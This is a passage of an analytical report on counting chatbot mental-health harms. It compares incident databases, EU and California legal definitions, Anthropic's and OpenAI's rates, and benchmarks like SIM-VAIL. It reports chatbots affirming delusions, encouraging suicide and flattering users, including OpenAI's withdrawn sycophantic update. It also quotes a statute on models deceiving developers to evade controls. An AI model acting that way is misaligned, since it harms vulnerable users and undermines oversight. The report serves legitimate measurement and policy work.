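The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, which is probably what happened with the seven November lawsuits against OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), dated 6 November, covers all seven. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), dated five days later, again covers seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California.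 A third record, OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025), also dated 6 November, covers suits by families in the United States and Canada and probably overlaps with both.

The software also makes the opposite error, grouping separate events together. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) combines a student's overdose in California, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. These events have nothing in common except ChatGPT and appearing in the same news coverage. The AI Incident Database has separate records that appear to match the overdose and the shooting.

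Splitting one incident into several raises the total and merging separate incidents lowers it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A story that stays in the news for weeks has more chances to be counted as several incidents, so the monitor probably overcounts the most publicized events.

### Comparing the two totals

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 through January 2026. The OECD's methodology page gives two averages for its monitor, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. At those rates, the monitor would add 920 or 2,760 records over the same 92 days, roughly 9 or 26 times the database's figure. These are long-run averages, so the actual number for those months could differ, but the gap is far too large to be explained by unusual variation in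 one quarter.

Part of the gap comes from hazards, which the OECD monitor includes in its total, while the database classifies most of them as issues and doesn't count them. One entry on the monitor's main page is headlined "China's Spy Chief Warns of AI-Driven National Security Threats". A warning with no event behind it would fail the first of the database's five questions.

The counts also differ because software can process a thousand groups of articles a day, whereas the database's editors search for duplicates, choose a date and write a summary for each incident. Some events that meet the database's definition are probably missing because nobody submitted them or had time to process them. Duplicates in the monitor widen the gap, though no one has published an estimate of how many there are.

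The monitor and the database also assign incidents to periods differently. The monitor follows the news day by day, while the database's quarterly figures count records by when the editors created them. Shamblin's death in July 2025, for example, belongs to the November batch. The quarterly figures can therefore rise because editors added more records, even if harmful incidents did not become more frequent.

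### Two legal definitions

Companies have to act on legal definitions, so lawmakers have drawn them more narrowly. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
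- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition does not mention psychological harm, but it does not limit "health" to physical health either. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes serious harm to health as "mental and/or physical". A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital would therefore probably qualify, while a night of anxiety would not. The company would still have to judge whether its system led to the episode, so the count depends on the attribution rule as well as the severity of the illness.

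California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" has to be one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
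- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law limits "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of event, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Psychological harm to a chatbot user does not qualify. Even a suicide would almost never count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it in the law's sense. If the plaintiffs proved all seven of the November cases in court, the number of critical safety incidents could stay the same.

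The table applies the four definitions as written, which is not always how editors and software have used them.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot affirms a delusion in a researcher's test | Issue | Hazard | No | No |
| A wife stops a man from acting on a chatbot's dangerous advice | Incident | Hazard | No | No |
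| A user enters hospital with psychosis that a chatbot made worse | Incident | Incident | Probably | No |
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Incident | Incident | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| A company estimates that 560,000 users show signs of crisis | Issue at most | Hazard at most | No | No |

California's narrow definition is reasonable for a law about catastrophes. But an official announcement that a year has passed without a critical safety incident would contain no information about AI-associated psychosis.

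### Why a total is not a rate

The AI Incident Database has been recording more incidents. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 for August to October 2025 (numbers 1153 to 1253). The next quarter had 108, and Atherton (2026) counts 148 for May to July 2026. In TIME, Booth (2026) cites the database's 50% year-on-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that AI's potential for harm has become clearer. These are real increases in recorded incidents, but several things besides more harm can cause them.

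Apart from the number of harms, publicity probably has the largest effect on how many incidents a database records. Suppose chatbots contribute to 10,000 serious harms a year and newspapers report one in 200. The database could gain 50 incidents that year. If press interest doubled the share to one in 100, it could gain 100, even though the number of harms stayed the same. The press coverage of "AI psychosis" in 2025 may have had this effect.

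Language and access to courts also affect whose cases appear in the database. Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to miss more of the harms that affect marginalized groups or happen inside private organizations. Incident 1783 concerns a 15-year-old boy who died in Lebanon, but his parents sued in California. A family that spoke only to a local Arabic-language paper would have been less likely to appear in the database. A lack of records from a country is therefore poor evidence that its users are safe.

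The rules for what counts as an incident have also changed. In Incident 511, Microsoft's Bing failed to find film showtimes because it had the date wrong. Under today's guide, that would normally count as ordinary friction rather than an incident. A graph from the early records to the present therefore mixes looser and stricter definitions, as American AIDS figures did when their case definition changed in 1993, except that nobody has recalculated the old incident totals under the new rules.

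Finally, calculating an incident rate requires a denominator. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page gives the example of commercial aviation, where deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970 after adjusting for passenger miles. Without that adjustment, the growth in flying would hide much of the improvement. For chatbots, the denominator might be users, conversations or hours of use, but the database has none of these. If incidents rise by a third while hours of use double, the number of incidents per hour falls by a third.

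According to the main page of the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. Total AI news is the wrong denominator for measuring risk, because the proportion depends on how journalists divide their attention. It can fall because AI has become safer, or because newspapers are printing more stories about share prices and data centres.

A severity score would fix a different problem, which is that a count gives a missed ropeway the same weight as a death. MIT uses a language model to rate each incident in ten categories of harm, based on the database's reports. These ratings could help readers find the worst cases in the database, but they can't add cases that newspapers never covered. The model may also rate an incident as more severe when the article about it is dramatic than when it is dry.

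### What the databases are for

The people who run the AI Incident Database mostly agree with these criticisms. Atherton and McGregor describe it as a selective public record and warn researchers against using its counts to compare safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They want it to preserve evidence of what happened and how institutions responded. Atherton similarly argues that the 2025 self-harm records matter even where causality isn't established, because they show how a chatbot can become part of a crisis.

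This is a good defence, because an air-crash investigator can learn from one wreck that a part fails in cold weather without knowing how many planes have the fault. Irwin's record likewise describes a particular failure, in which ChatGPT kept affirming a theory while its user became manic. An engineer could write a test for that failure however many people it has happened to. Variants could be especially useful here, since McGregor and colleagues proposed them partly to give developers many examples of inputs that had produced harm, for use in safety testing. Similar cases are more convenient for that purpose when they are grouped under one incident number than when each is listed separately.

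The defence works less well for the OECD, which has larger ambitions. Perset and colleagues also want countries to learn from harms elsewhere and prevent them from recurring, and their framework of 29 reporting criteria suits that aim. But they expect incident reporting to help policymakers identify high-risk systems too. A system can have many incidents because it is dangerous, because it is popular or because reporters write about it, and policymakers can't tell which from a list of events. The OECD plans to let anyone submit incidents to the monitor, which should bring in some cases the news missed. But people can only submit harms they have noticed and connected with an AI system, so this would add a new source of selection.

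## Can harm rates be compared between AI companies?

AI companies know how many users and conversations their products have, so they have the denominators that incident databases lack. Each company could therefore publish a rate of harm, and a regulator could compare the rates. The figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can't yet be compared this way because the two companies counted different things in different units. A ranking based on their percentages would mostly reflect differences in their methods.

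### What Anthropic has counted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment". A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment.

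A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as technical work, and ones where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several written scales.

| What the detector looked for | Kind of count | Share of conversations |
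|---|---|---|
| Severe "reality distortion potential": Claude confirms a delusional belief or gives fabricated information | Model behaviour | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability: the user is in an acute crisis or in danger | User signal | About 0.3% |
| "Actualized" reality distortion: the user shows signs of having adopted a false belief | Harm outcome, as far as the transcript reveals it | 0.048% |
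| "Actualized" action distortion: for example, the user sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it | Harm outcome, as far as the transcript reveals it | 0.018% |

Anthropic's 0.076% measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the similarity is a coincidence. A man who writes that his neighbours are inserting thoughts into his head could count in OpenAI's figure however well ChatGPT replies, but he would count in Anthropic's only if Claude agreed with him. Anthropic's criterion also covers fabricated information, so some of the affected users may have had no delusion.

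Severe vulnerability is closer to what OpenAI counted, since it describes the user. But it includes people facing domestic violence, bereavement or financial collapse, most of whom are presumably not psychotic.

The actualized figures come closest to counting harm. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably minimums, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. The researchers tuned the detectors behind these figures on only a handful of positive examples, so the error rates are largely unknown.

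Anthropic's other publications are even harder to compare with OpenAI's estimate. Anthropic's report on user well-being describes a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with helplines. The report gives scores on several tests of Claude's replies, but not the share of users or conversations that the classifier flags. In a study of emotional support, Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations. Those conversations are a small and unusual part of Claude's traffic, and resisting a request is often the right thing to do.

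### One harm in five units

Suppose two companies have 10,000 users each, and seven users of each product show signs of a crisis in a given week. Company A reports the share of users affected, which is 0.07%. Company B reports the share of conversations flagged. Its users have ten conversations each that week, and each affected user shows the signs in only one of them, so it reports seven out of 100,000, or 0.007%. Company B looks ten times safer because it counts conversations instead of users.

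Choosing a different unit or period would change the figure further. The next table assumes that everyone uses the chatbot daily, that the seven flagged conversations happen one per day, and that each conversation has 20 messages, two of which show the signs in a flagged conversation.

| What the company reports | Flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in four weeks, with different people affected each week | 28 | 10,000 | 0.28% |
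| Users in a week | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Users in a day | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 7 | 100,000 | 0.007% |
| Messages | 14 | 2,000,000 | 0.0007% |

The highest rate is 400 times the lowest, though nothing about the users or the chatbot has changed.

Dividing by ten would not reliably convert a rate per user into a rate per conversation. Suppose that Claude's users also average ten conversations a week. If each affected user had one conversation with severe reality distortion, Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations would correspond to 0.76% of users. If all ten of an affected user's conversations were severe, it would correspond to 0.076% of users. If the affected users were unusually heavy users who each had 50 severe conversations a week, it would correspond to 0.015% of users. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so their data can't show which figure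 is closest to the truth.

### Thresholds and detectors

Sharma and colleagues' main rates cover only conversations rated severe, the top level of each scale. Their closer analysis of reality distortion drew on about 7,200 conversations that the detector had rated moderate or severe. If those were all the conversations at the two levels, the combined rate was about 0.48%, six times the severe rate. On the same assumption, the 31,222 conversations for vulnerability give a combined rate of about 2%, also roughly six times the severe rate. A company that published its combined rate would therefore look much worse than an identical company that published only its severe rate.

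Raters can easily confuse neighbouring levels. To check the detector, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable for describing broad patterns, but an error of one level can move a conversation into or out of the severe count.

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure false positives at rates this low. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the detector had wrongly rated as severe 1% of the 110,233 conversations it processed, it would have produced about 1,100 false positives. A detector with that error rate would still have a 60% chance of making no such mistake in a test of 50. Nothing suggests that the whole figure is error, but Sharma and colleagues caution that their method doesn't give precise rates, and a difference of 0.02 percentage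 points between two companies would mean very little.

Complaint counts would be a poor measure of this kind of harm, though some companies might prefer them because complaints are easier to collect than classifier ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. The same was true of conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he is a prophet has no reason to complain.

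### Different users

Two companies could report different rates even if they used the same unit, threshold and detector, because different people use their products. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with below 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of Claude's traffic.

Suppose two chatbots behave identically, each with a harm rate of 6% in personal conversations and 0.5% in technical ones. If 80% of the first chatbot's conversations are technical, compared with 20% of the second's, and the rest are personal, the second chatbot's overall harm rate is 4.9%, about three times the first's 1.6%.

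Epidemiologists usually correct for this with a standard method called direct standardization, which they use, for example, to compare death rates in a town full of pensioners and a town full of students. For the chatbots, an analyst would apply each company's rates by topic to the same mix of topics. If half the conversations were personal and half technical, both chatbots would have a rate of 3.25%. Each company would have to publish its rates by topic, as Sharma and colleagues did, and use the same list of topics.

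Standardization corrects only for differences that the companies record. People who talk to a companion app about their relationships may be lonelier than people who talk to Claude about theirs, and a topic label wouldn't capture that. Age matters too, since first episodes of psychosis are more common in people under 30. Anthropic requires its users to be at least 18, while ChatGPT has many teenage users.

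Products also differ in how long people use them. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* (2025) puts average use of Character.AI, a companion app, at around two hours a day. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. If the two products carried the same risk per hour, someone using Character.AI for two hours would face eight times the daily risk of a teenager using ChatGPT for 15 minutes. That difference would appear in a rate per user but not in a rate per hour. Parents might want the rate per user, while an engineer comparing the two models might want the rate per hour.

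Harm rates can also depend on which conversations a company samples. When Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, it kept about 22% for closer inspection, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic. A company that sampled only rated conversations would probably find a much higher harm rate than one that sampled from all conversations.

### What a standard test can compare

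A standard test removes most of these differences by giving every chatbot the same users. DelusionEval uses real conversation logs, while SIM-VAIL, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, uses simulated people. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes SIM-VAIL's 30 user profiles, which combine five psychological vulnerabilities with six intentions. According to the University of Oxford, whose researchers led the work with colleagues at University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, the vulnerabilities include psychosis, mania and depression. A simulated user might want the chatbot to agree with them, play down their difficulties or endorse something risky.

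An AI model plays each user for up to ten turns, and another model scores the exchanges on 13 dimensions of clinical risk. The researchers tested nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama. They ran 810 conversations, which works out to 90 per chatbot, or three for each profile.

Concerning behaviour was widespread, though newer models showed significantly less of it. It often built up gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the thinking behind the user's vulnerability. Replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. A chatbot's safety also depended strongly on the user's vulnerability and on how the conversation developed, which is why Veith Weilnhammer, the lead author, argues that no single overall score can capture it. The results are therefore poorly suited to ranking companies,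 but they are useful for comparing how several chatbots treat the same simulated psychotic user.

The blogger epachesky objects in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* that such tests consist of AI talking to AI, with another AI as the judge and little clinical input. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), clinicians rated some of the same interactions as the AI judge, and the two sets of ratings agreed substantially. This partly answers the objection because it supports using the AI judge, but it doesn't show that the simulated users behave as real patients would.

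SIM-VAIL's ten-turn conversations are also short for this subject. In one group of Claude conversations with severe reality distortion, Claude validated beliefs about surveillance and persecution over roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more. SIM-VAIL would miss any failures that first appear after the tenth turn. Some of its samples are small too. If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each chatbot had only 18 with a psychotic user.

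The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic's well-being report gives these scores for two models it released in late 2025:

| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| A longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 86% | 78% |
| Taking over an older model's conversation about mental health struggles or self-harm | 91% | 73% |
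| Taking over an older model's conversation and correcting sycophancy | 10% | 16.5% |

The two models tie on the first test, Opus is better on the next two, and Sonnet is better on the last. The 10% is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic didn't select those older conversations for bad replies, and some may have needed no correction. If one company published only the first test and another only the second, the first company would look almost perfect. Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai, so those tests measure the model rather than the product people use.

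Tests of this kind can't measure how many people a chatbot harms. The Oxford researchers warn that SIM-VAIL deliberately stresses the chatbots, so its results aren't estimates of how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. Suppose Company A's chatbot gives a harmful reply to 10% of simulated users in crisis and Company B's to 5%. If 1,000 of every million real users at Company A are in crisis, about 100 will get a harmful reply. If Company B runs a companion app where 4,000 in every million are in crisis, about 200 will, twice as many as at Company A even though Company B's model is safer. A buyer choosing a model would want the test result, while a health department deciding where to send help would need the number of people affected.

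### A shared sample for checking detectors

To count the people affected, companies have to run detectors on their own traffic, and different detectors can give different counts. Medical laboratories with different equipment have a similar problem, and one established solution is to send every laboratory the same specimens and compare the results. For chatbots, a neutral body could assemble a set of conversations and have clinicians label them under one written definition. Every company would then run its own detector on the set and publish the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

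Suppose that 0.07% of users are true cases at both Company A and Company B. Company A's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, so it flags 0.113% of users. Company B's has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, so it flags 0.045%. Company A's reported rate is two and a half times as high, partly because its detector finds more of the true cases. Anyone who knew both detectors' sensitivity and specificity could use the correction formula given earlier to recover 0.07% for both companies.

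The sample would have to be large. Among 100,000 users who are not cases, Company A's detector would wrongly flag about 50 and Company B's about 10, a big enough difference to tell the detectors apart. Clinicians could not read 100,000 histories, but they could read every history that at least one company's detector flagged, plus a random selection of the rest. Measuring sensitivity requires a second set with a higher proportion of cases, because a random 100,000 users would include only about 70. That set should include mild and ambiguous cases, or every detector will seem more sensitive than it is.

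Anthropic has released its prompts and rating scales so that others can make comparisons. A rival that used them would at least share Anthropic's definitions and thresholds. But different models give different ratings with the same prompt. In Anthropic's check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within one level of the human label 90% of the time, compared with 96% for Opus. Other companies would presumably use their own models, so each would still need to measure its model's error rates.

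A shared sample has two weaknesses that more conversations won't fix. Clinicians agree only moderately on what a delusion is, so each history would need several raters and a rule for settling disagreements. A detector's specificity can also change from one product to another. The conversations that Anthropic's detector rated as moderately vulnerable included a group of extended role-plays about fictional characters in crisis. The same detector would probably raise many more false alarms on a role-play app than on the shared sample. Each company should therefore also have clinicians check a random sample of what its detector flags in its own traffic.

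#### Privacy and gaming

Privacy is a serious reason not to give raw conversations to rival companies. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and removing a name may not disguise someone whose story is unusual. The scheme is still possible, because the neutral body could use donated conversations and run the companies' detectors itself, so that no company sees the text. Anthropic already tests its models on conversations that users shared through a feedback button. Donors won't be typical, though, and simulated conversations could fill only some of the gaps. The error rates themselves can be published without revealing anything about any user.

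Companies might also game the sample. They could train a detector on the labelled conversations, or submit a better detector than the one they use every day. The neutral body could keep the labels secret, replace part of the sample each year and have an auditor confirm that the company submitted the detector it uses every day. These measures would reduce gaming, which is a problem for most benchmarks, but wouldn't eliminate it.

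On the other hand, the scheme would remove a worse incentive that exists now. A company that publishes only a raw rate can lower it by making its detector less sensitive. If the company also had to publish the detector's sensitivity, correcting the rate for sensitivity would cancel that reduction, and readers would see that the detector was missing people.

### What California will count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post each company's number online.

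These counts won't be comparable between companies. The law requires companies to report the number of notices, but not the number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate. The report must include only the listed items, so companies can't add those figures to it. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name one, and it doesn't specify whether to count notices shown outside California. It doesn't mention psychosis or mania.

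Two companies could also count the same conversation differently. If a user sends six worrying messages, a chatbot that shows a helpline after each one adds six to its company's total, and a chatbot that shows it once per conversation adds one. Anthropic's classifier is meant to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real distress, so a novelist could add to the count if the law applies to Claude. It may not, because the law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and a trade group complained during the debate that this phrase was vague. A company whose detector misses most of the people it should refer will report a low total, and may look safer than a company that refers people readily and reports a high one.

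An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, was somewhat better. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and, separately, how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required independent audits of the platforms and published summaries. The enacted law requires neither the two counts nor the audits. Even the earlier version didn't specify a denominator or a common method for detecting suicidal thoughts.

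In September 2026, California added a second law, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and to cite the public benchmarks they consulted (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). That may encourage standard tests, but each company still chooses its own method. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but only a high-level summary will be made public. Earlier versions of the bill included a yearly public report by the attorney general, but the final one does not, according to the bill history from CalMatters (2026).

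The new law doesn't require companies to count harms, and it leaves the 2025 reporting rule unchanged. A modest amendment to that rule would make the numbers far more useful if it had companies report how many different users received a referral, how many people used the product that year, and their detector's sensitivity and specificity on a shared sample.

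## How do definitions set safety priorities?

Chatbot companies mostly test for harms they have already defined. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI describes five steps for improving ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. Staff define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and then measure again. If nobody defines a harm at the first step, nobody measures it or tests for it, and it often goes unfixed.

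### From category to test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although staff also checked replies on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the formal test results were good and the people who tried the update liked it.

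OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, which shows that a company can fix a harm it has no test for. But many users noticed this sudden change at once, while someone with a slowly growing delusion may never complain.

The default model of 15 August 2025 also launched before OpenAI had standard tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI had made some measurements, though, and reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. When OpenAI later ran the new tests, the August model scored 51% on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health (the figure given earlier). It scored 87% and 81% on two tests for self-harm, a category with longstanding tests.

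OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests in October. The updated model scored 93% on mental health, a gain of 65 percentage points, and 98% on emotional reliance, a gain of 47. None of the other 11 categories gained more than 13 points. This fits the idea that giving a harm its own category leads to a fix, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models handled badly.

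With the tests in place, OpenAI could detect smaller setbacks. According to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on both new tests. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate. Having two categories also made it possible to detect a decline in a voice model that a mental health score alone would not have shown. On one set of prompts, the new voice model and its predecessor both scored 0.90 for mental health, but the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

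In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and in August it published its first dedicated tests for users under 18. In September it introduced MentalHealthBench, acknowledging that most existing evaluations had focused on emergencies and left a gap in what was known about other mental health conversations (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). All three kinds of test appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October.

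Anthropic's late-2025 tests covered suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce tested 77 variants of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It simulated over 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with ambiguous requests, such as role-play about suicide. This may be because companies worked hardest on the cases they had defined, though ambiguous requests would be harder anyway.

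### Harms that "psychosis" leaves out

Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep little and take risks, and it can occur without psychosis. OpenAI's mental health test combines mania, psychosis and isolated delusions in one score. If a tenth of the test conversations involved mania and the pass rate on those fell from 90% to 50%, the overall score would drop by only four points. The evidence that chatbots contribute to mania is thin. Au Yeung and colleagues describe the link as a proposal, and the Danish records include only a few patients whose mania had worsened. Østergaard's patient, the student who used ChatGPT for his thesis, had delusions as well as mania, so a count of psychosis would already include him.

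Emotional dependence is easier to track because OpenAI gave it a separate category. The category covers users who may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Au Yeung and colleagues think intense dependence may resemble a behavioural addiction more than psychosis. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the attachment leaves these users worse off, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already isolated.

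For eating disorders, there is early evidence of harm and some evidence of poor replies. The Danish researchers found five patients whose chatbot use may have worsened an eating disorder. OpenAI's rules already prohibited using ChatGPT to promote eating disorders, according to a safety document it published in October (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) later reported scores from the first tests for under-18s. Eating disorders had the lowest score of the six categories, at 64% for the previous default model and 81% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on these tests, so the rise may be noise. The adult results in the same document do not include eating disorders.

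The effect of chatbots on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is mostly conjecture. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts and repeat certain acts to relieve them. Some repeatedly ask for reassurance, which calms the fear briefly but strengthens the urge to ask again. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could let this cycle continue endlessly. Some of the Danish patients used one compulsively, but that doesn't establish that their OCD would have been milder without it.

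This harm would also be hard to detect with a test that scores each reply separately. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 40 times whether she could have caught HIV from a door handle, and each time it correctly tells her no. Every reply is accurate and kind, so all 40 could pass even though the conversation reinforces her compulsion.

### What the vivid label achieved

The term "AI psychosis" probably attracted more attention than a careful list of these conditions would have. Au Yeung and colleagues credit public discussion with bringing new industry safeguards and research funding, in addition to the pressure on companies described earlier. OpenAI, for example, announced grants in 2025.

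The clearest example of that pressure is the letter that 42 Attorneys General (2025), the chief legal officers of their states and territories, sent to 13 AI companies on 9 December. They cited deaths, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis, and asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. The changes included safety tests before release, recall procedures for dangerous products, independent audits, warnings to users exposed to harmful replies, and published statistics on complaints about sycophancy. A letter creates no new legal duty, but these officials enforce consumer protection law and warned that the companies might already be breaking it.

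The letter also covers harms unrelated to psychosis, such as sexual grooming, encouraging eating disorders and advising a child to stop taking psychiatric medication. So paying attention to one vivid harm does not have to mean neglecting the others.

However, its central definition is far too broad for counting. The attorneys general define "delusional output" as anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", including replies that make the chatbot seem human. Under this definition, even a wrong train time would count. A company that logged every such reply would get a very large total, made up mostly of ordinary mistakes, and would struggle to find the replies that fed someone's delusion.

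It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the label. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update before "AI psychosis" was a familiar phrase, and the suicides of teenagers would have alarmed officials whatever the problem was called. The phrase appears in the letter only in a footnote, in the title of a cited article.

### A false improvement

Changing the boundaries of an existing harm category can make a company's product look safer. Suppose a chatbot answers badly in 400 of 1,000 severe conversations. The company then widens its definition to include 4,000 milder conversations, 200 of which have bad answers. The rate of bad answers falls from 40% to 12%, even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

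| Conversations included | Bad answers | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (old definition) | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Mild (newly added) | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |
| Severe and mild (new definition) | 600 | 5,000 | 12% |

The failure rate falls from 40% to 12%, although the model and the answers it gives users have not changed. Epidemiologists would call this a change in case mix. It can happen without any dishonesty, since there are good reasons to include milder cases. It can also happen under a fixed written definition, if a more sensitive classifier starts finding milder conversations.

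A change of definition can also make an improved model look worse. If the company later improved the model so that it failed in only 30% of severe conversations, but went back to the old definition, the published rate would rise from 12% to 30%. Publishing separate rates for severe and mild conversations would prevent both errors.

### Reading OpenAI's 65–80% cuts

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in live traffic, its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's post also includes clinician ratings and automated test scores, which show different reductions. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

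| Area | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% (failures fell from 73% to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

The 70% cut in the invented example falls within OpenAI's range, so the size of a cut can't show whether it is real. This is no evidence that OpenAI's cuts came from a change in case mix. To judge them, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI used the same definition and detector in both periods, and whether the share of severe conversations stayed the same. The post doesn't give this information for the live traffic.

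The starting rate matters as well. A 65% cut could take failures from 40% to 14%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI doesn't publish the failure rates in live use before or after the cut.

The reported cuts also don't show how serious the remaining failures are. They apply to replies that "do not fully comply" with the developer's guidelines, which could mean anything from a clumsy phrase to agreeing with a delusion. If 90 of every 100 failures were minor, an update could achieve a 65% cut by removing only minor failures, leaving all ten serious ones in place.

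The improved model may not account for the whole reduction either. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the reduction to additional safeguards as well as the model. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who gets a better reply, but it matters to another company that wants to use the model without those safeguards.

Still, the improvement is probably real. Case mix can't explain the automated results if both models answered the same test conversations, and the clinicians' ratings also show an improvement. The size of the improvement for actual users is much less certain.

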